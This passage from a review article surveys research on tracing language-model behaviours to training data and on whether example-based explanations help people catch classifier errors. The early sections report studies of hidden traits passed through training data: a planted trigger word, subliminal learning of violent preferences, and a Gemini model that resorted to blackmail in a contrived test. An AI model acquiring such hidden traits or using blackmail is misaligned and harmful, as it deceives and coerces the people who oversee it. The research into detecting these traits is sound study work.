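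To look for individual answers, Nautiyal generated new ones with the partly trained model and calculated a gradient for each. The model now wrote "QZXBT" in most of its answers, so answers without it were improbable, and a measure of fluency could identify the behaviour as well as the gradients could. The table shows the AUC, corrected for fluency, for using the gradients to distinguish answers with "QZXBT" from those without it.

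| Training run | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| First, with a new sample of answers | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Second | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Second, with a new sample of answers | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Third | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Judging by the first run alone, the direction of the gradient contains no useful information. The second run suggested the opposite, but a new sample from the same model removed most of the evidence. The behaviour itself also varied between runs with identical settings. By the end of training, the model responded with "QZXBT" to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts in the three runs.

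One of Nautiyal's results did hold in all three runs. The gradient for only the "QZXBT" part of an answer pointed in a similar direction to the gradient for the same word in the model's other answers. In the gradient for a whole answer, the other tokens outweigh the few important ones. Scoring parts of answers may therefore work better than scoring whole ones, but it is unclear how to do this for a behaviour such as flattery, which has no single telltale word. The experiment also covered only one artificial behaviour in one model with 1.5 billion weights.

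### Traits with no visible source

In subliminal learning, a language model acquires a trait from data that appear unrelated to that trait. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, explain that this can happen when a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model that started from the same weights. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models came to favour owls or murder in this way, though the training data contained no references to violence.

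Even a correct list of responsible examples explains little in such cases. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) show this with meaningless data. They trained models to continue lists of random numbers between 0 and 999. They then estimated how strongly learning each number would push a model towards naming a particular animal, such as the elephant, as its favourite.

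Next, they trained a new copy of the original model on the same lists but excluded some numbers from the loss, so that the model did not learn to predict them. By choosing which numbers to exclude, they could change the animal the model named. The numbers identified by the influence estimates therefore did affect the answer, but nobody could see a connection between those numbers and elephants. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between random seeds and orders of the data for the same model. Long and Paulo describe the results as preliminary and are unsure why the method works.

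Hidden traits can also spread when commercial models are trained. Engels and Nanda at Google DeepMind studied a version of Gemini that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The model had three unwanted traits: it expressed negative emotions, was confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing training examples that displayed these traits often did surprisingly little to prevent them.

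Engels and Nanda concluded that the blackmail and the confusion about dates came largely from the teacher model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed both traits, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. Perhaps the teacher's remaining answers still carried the traits, while the replacements gave the student model something different to imitate. The researchers still don't know which examples, or which characteristics of them, pass on the traits that survive filtering.

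In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda started with a dataset and tried to find out what trait it would pass on, rather than starting with a bad output and looking for its cause. They point out that a language model can often find the responsible documents when the behaviour is obvious from the text, but that this is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the data. They therefore tested their method, GradDiff, on Phantom Transfer, a dataset that includes answers from a teacher with a hidden trait and answers from a clean teacher. GradDiff identified the hidden trait without a prior description of it.

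This is closer to a forecast than the studies of emergent misalignment are, because an engineer could in principle learn about a trait before a model displays it. But Phantom Transfer is an easier case than most, because engineers rarely have a clean version of a real dataset for comparison and don't know whether the dataset contains a hidden trait.

### Tracing behaviour to parts of a corpus

If a behaviour comes from many documents that each contribute a little, scoring whole categories may be more reliable than scoring individual documents. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, did this for the data used to train OLMo 3 7B from scratch. They sorted documents into 576 categories by combining 24 topics, such as literature, with 24 formats, such as question-and-answer forums. They then averaged the influence scores of up to 10,000 documents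 from each category. If the errors in the scores are independent, the average of 10,000 scores has an error 100 times smaller than that of a single score.

They compared four tests, covering reasoning about social situations, reasoning about science, knowledge of the social sciences, and knowledge of science and mathematics. Technical documentation had a strong positive influence on every test except social reasoning, which drew more on literature, writing about social life, and customer support. Customer support about literature had the most influence on social reasoning. That result is hard to interpret, so knowing which category was influential doesn't always explain the behaviour, even when the category has a clear name.

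To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues trained the model to forget influential documents from each topic and compared the damage with that from forgetting random documents from the same topic. For social reasoning, forgetting the influential documents clearly did more harm. For science and mathematics knowledge, the evidence of greater harm was weak, and for social-science knowledge there was no significant difference. For scientific reasoning, forgetting influential documents tended to do slightly less harm than forgetting random ones. This causal test therefore supported the category scores for only one of the four abilities. The project took about 37,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, so few teams could repeat it for each behaviour that worries them.

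*DebugLM* (2026) avoids the search by tagging each training example with its dataset and training the model to produce the right tag along with its answer. For comparison, a keyword search of the training data identified the right dataset for 96% of answers in two of five test datasets, but for 15% in another and for none in a fourth. The tags are available only for models trained this way. Each tag identifies a whole dataset, so an engineer fixing a bad answer still has to find out which examples in that dataset matter.

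## Do examples help people notice that a prediction is wrong?

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping the reader. Researchers rarely tested early explanations by example on people, but have since run larger experiments. Similar examples helped people catch the model's errors in some experiments but made those errors more convincing in others. The effect depends largely on whether people can tell the possible answers apart and whether they learn how the model did on the examples.

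### Liking an explanation and using it well

Researchers can evaluate an explanation by asking people whether they like or trust it, testing whether it lets them predict the model's output, or checking whether they reject the model's wrong answers and accept its right ones. The last test has to count both kinds of answer, because people could catch every error by rejecting every answer, or keep every right answer by accepting them all, without using the explanation.

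In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer and then saw an AI's suggestion. When the two differed, people with no experience of AI who were given written explanations switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time if it was right and 73% if it was wrong. The explanations were persuasive, but they hardly helped these people tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

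People's preferences can also be a poor guide to what helps them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people dealt best with a model's errors under the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes growing criticism that trust questionnaires are unreliable and prone to bias, and instead measures how much people rely on the AI. Only one type of explanation, a counterfactual that gives a range of values, significantly increased reliance in that study, though greater reliance is an improvement only when the AI is right.

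SimplEx rebuilds a patient's representation by blending those of known patients. The evidence from doctors on this method consists of opinions. Crabbé and colleagues showed ten clinicians a single case, in which the model predicted that a patient called Joe would die of prostate cancer. The blend was 66% Bill, who had died of it, and 34% Max, who had survived. The clinicians then rated five statements.

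| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights in the blend are important | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Giving every patient the same weight loses valuable information | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| It is important to know which features make two patients similar or different | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinicians should be able to choose the patients for comparison | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| If Bill had not died of his cancer, the prediction for Joe would be in doubt | 6 | 1 | 3 |

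A survey of ten clinicians can show what some doctors want, but it is too small to show how common their views are. Even if the ten were a random sample, six agreeing would be compatible with support from between 26% and 88% of clinicians. Only the statement about features clearly has majority support, with a range of about 55% to nearly 100%. The survey also didn't test whether SimplEx helped anyone recognise a wrong prediction.

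Medical training doesn't guarantee that doctors will notice errors. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes a large experiment in which medical experts made simulated clinical decisions. Written explanations led to severe overreliance, where experts accepted wrong advice, but could help when combined with heatmaps, which highlight the important parts of an image. The experiment did not include explanations by example.

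### Similar images of objects and dogs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, compared examples with heatmaps. They recruited 320 members of the public, who each looked at 30 photographs and judged whether an image classifier had labelled each one correctly. Half the participants saw photographs drawn from all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the other half saw only dogs, which they had to sort by breed.

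Everyone saw the classifier's answer, its confidence, a short definition of the predicted class and three random images from that class. Some also saw a heatmap, and others also saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph. The table shows results for unaltered photographs and includes only one of the three types of heatmap tested.

| Additional explanation | ImageNet: errors rejected | ImageNet: correct answers accepted | Dogs: errors rejected | Dogs: correct answers accepted |
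|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 85.6% | 41.7% | 75.1% |
| Heatmap | 59.4% | 89.1% | 39.5% | 77.9% |
| Three similar images | 63.3% | 89.3% | 33.0% | 79.6% |

On ImageNet, seeing similar images made people a little better at both accepting correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. On dog images, it made them more willing to accept any prediction, right or wrong.

This is probably because all the similar images came from the predicted class. When the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, another colourful bird, the images showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. But when it confuses two nearly identical breeds of dog, the closest images of the wrong breed will also resemble the dog in the photo. The researchers also point out that few people are experts on dogs. However, participants shown similar images did no better on breeds they said they knew (56%)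 than on others (58%), so general familiarity with a breed doesn't seem to be enough.

The results were similar for adversarial examples. On ImageNet, showing people similar images raised the share of adversarial examples they rejected by about 4 percentage points, to 75%. On dog images, people did best when they saw only the confidence score.

The classifier was wrong on half of the unaltered photographs, far more often than it normally is. When the researchers weighted the results by how often each kind of photograph occurs in practice, similar images gave the best overall accuracy even for dogs, at 82.9%. Overall accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer errors, because most of the classifier's ordinary answers are right and similar images led people to accept more of them. People accepted 97% of the correct answers in which the classifier was very confident, compared with 87% without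 similar images.

### Similar images of birds

A larger experiment with 709 people found the same problem with bird images. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, compared an ordinary classifier with one that takes a vote among similar training images and shows up to five of them. They also tested a classifier that matches small patches of the images and marks the five most important matches. The 96.3% figure below is calculated from the overall accuracy.

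| What people saw with the answer | Errors rejected | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.2% | 89.9% |
| Similar images | 33.2% | 96.3% |
| Similar images with matching patches marked | 53.5% | 86.0% |

Each group judged a different classifier, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of error each classifier made. The same problem affects the ImageNet result, where people with no explanation did best (81.6%) and people shown similar images did worst (75.8%). The earlier experiment, which this result seems to contradict, is better evidence about the effect of the images because everyone in it judged the same classifier.

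A fairer test of the marked patches compared the same bird images with and without the marks. Accuracy was 69.7% with the marks and 65.7% without them, a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that marks on the background make people doubt an answer because they show that the classifier matched something other than the bird. On ImageNet, the marks made no significant difference.

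### Prototypes

Prototype networks such as ProtoPNet also compare patches, but with patches stored during training. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 experiments, each with 50 people, on prototypes and heatmaps. They hid the names of the bird species so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

Participants believed 73% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 54% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, which arranges its comparisons in a decision tree, the figures were 66% and 63%. People were thus poor at using the prototypes to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues see confirmation bias in these results, meaning that an explanation makes people believe the prediction it accompanies. But nobody judged the predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the belief the prototypes caused.

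In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the right one. For images that the networks had classified correctly, participants chose the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. People's ratings of how similar the patches were had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's scores. If a network scores similarity differently from how people judge it, seeing the matched patches won't help them check its reasoning.

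The participants still valued the explanations. They would give them up for a model that was 6 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 11 points more accurate for high-risk ones. After learning their scores, they rated their understanding of the method slightly lower.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, and that such ratings are unreliable. HIVE also hid the networks' similarity scores and showed the prototypes class by class, although many such networks don't decide that way. People might therefore do better with the full explanation, but Kim and colleagues had simplified it because it was too complex for participants in their pilot studies.

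### Examples with a record of past errors

The image experiments showed people similar examples, but not whether the model had classified them correctly. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that included this information. The 26 participants either used facts such as age and occupation to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or judged which of five professions a short biography described.

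Each participant first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases with an AI's prediction, half of them with scores for how much each feature or word had counted and half with the two most similar training examples. Each example was shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The table shows how often people were right across both tasks combined, based on the researchers' counts.

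| Explanation | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with AI | AI right: alone | AI right: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | 40% | 21% | 73% | 88% |
| Two similar examples | 49% | 44% | 68% | 88% |

When the AI was right, people reached the same accuracy with feature scores as with examples, although their initial accuracy was slightly lower on the cases later shown with examples. When the AI was wrong, feature scores led people to abandon many of their own correct answers, while examples did much less harm.

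Whether the AI had misclassified the examples seems to explain much of this. In 23 of the cases shown with examples, the AI had misclassified both examples. It was also wrong about all 23 new cases, and people gave the right answer in 20 of them. In another 33 cases, the AI was wrong even though it had classified both examples correctly, and people were right in only 9. The examples therefore warned people mainly when the AI had made errors on similar cases before. This supports the advice of Crabbé and colleagues to check whether the network was right about the patients in a blend.

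With examples, people were right 71% of the time on both tasks, compared with about 60% for their own accuracy and 62.5% for the AI's. But the researchers had chosen many cases that the AI got wrong. Its normal accuracy was 80.8% on incomes and 75.4% on biographies. If people behaved the same way with a normal share of errors, they would score about 81% and 76%, no better than the AI alone. The sample was also small, and nearly three-quarters of the participants were experts in machine learning or used it often. Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory and cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples were less helpful than feature scores.

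### Showing rival answers

If similar images from one class make a wrong prediction look well founded, showing images from other classes too might help. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *PCNN* with 60 people and photographs of birds. One group saw similar images from the predicted species only. The other saw one image from each of the five species that the classifier ranked most likely.

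People rejected 22% of the wrong answers with one species and 49% with five, but the share of correct answers they accepted fell from 91% to 80%. Their overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6%, in a test where about half the answers were wrong.

In normal use, this classifier is right 88.6% of the time. If people's behaviour stayed the same, then for every 1,000 predictions the rival images would help them catch about 31 more errors but also make them reject about 99 more correct answers. Their accuracy would fall from 83% to 76%, and they would do better with or without the images by accepting every prediction. The rival images would raise accuracy only if more than about 29% of the predictions were wrong. They could still be worthwhile where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, for instance if rejecting a prediction only leads to a second test.

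The same images were more useful to another network. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues trained one to detect whether two photographs show the same species, and used its outputs to adjust the classifier's scores. Accuracy on birds rose from 85.8% to 88.6% without human help, though the combined system was about seven times slower.

Another way to limit false alarms is to challenge people only when they trust the AI too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing arguments against the AI's answer at such moments reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved people's final decisions. Showing these arguments all the time was less effective, perhaps because people then paid less attention to them. The study didn't use examples, but a system could show rival images at the same moments.

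### Predicting what a model will do

Few of these experiments tested whether people could predict a model's output, and none tested it with examples. Kim and colleagues tested it with heatmaps, again asking people to choose among explanations for several species. With the better of two methods, participants identified the network's choice 69% of the time when the network was right and 54% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fel and others that is closer to a forecast, in which people studied a model's predictions with explanations and then had to predict its answers for new images without explanations.

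*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) compared people's decisions on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data across three tasks and found a clear difference. Interactive explanations made the AI seem more useful but did little to improve people's decisions, and may have reinforced their biases. The "examples" in the title are the inputs people judged, not explanations by example, and people saw the AI's help while deciding.

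None of these studies asked people to forecast how a model would behave on a new kind of data. An experiment could show people a pedestrian detector's daytime predictions alongside similar training images, then ask them to forecast which night-time scenes it will get wrong. A second group would make the same forecasts after seeing only the daytime predictions, and comparing the two groups' accuracy would show whether the examples helped.
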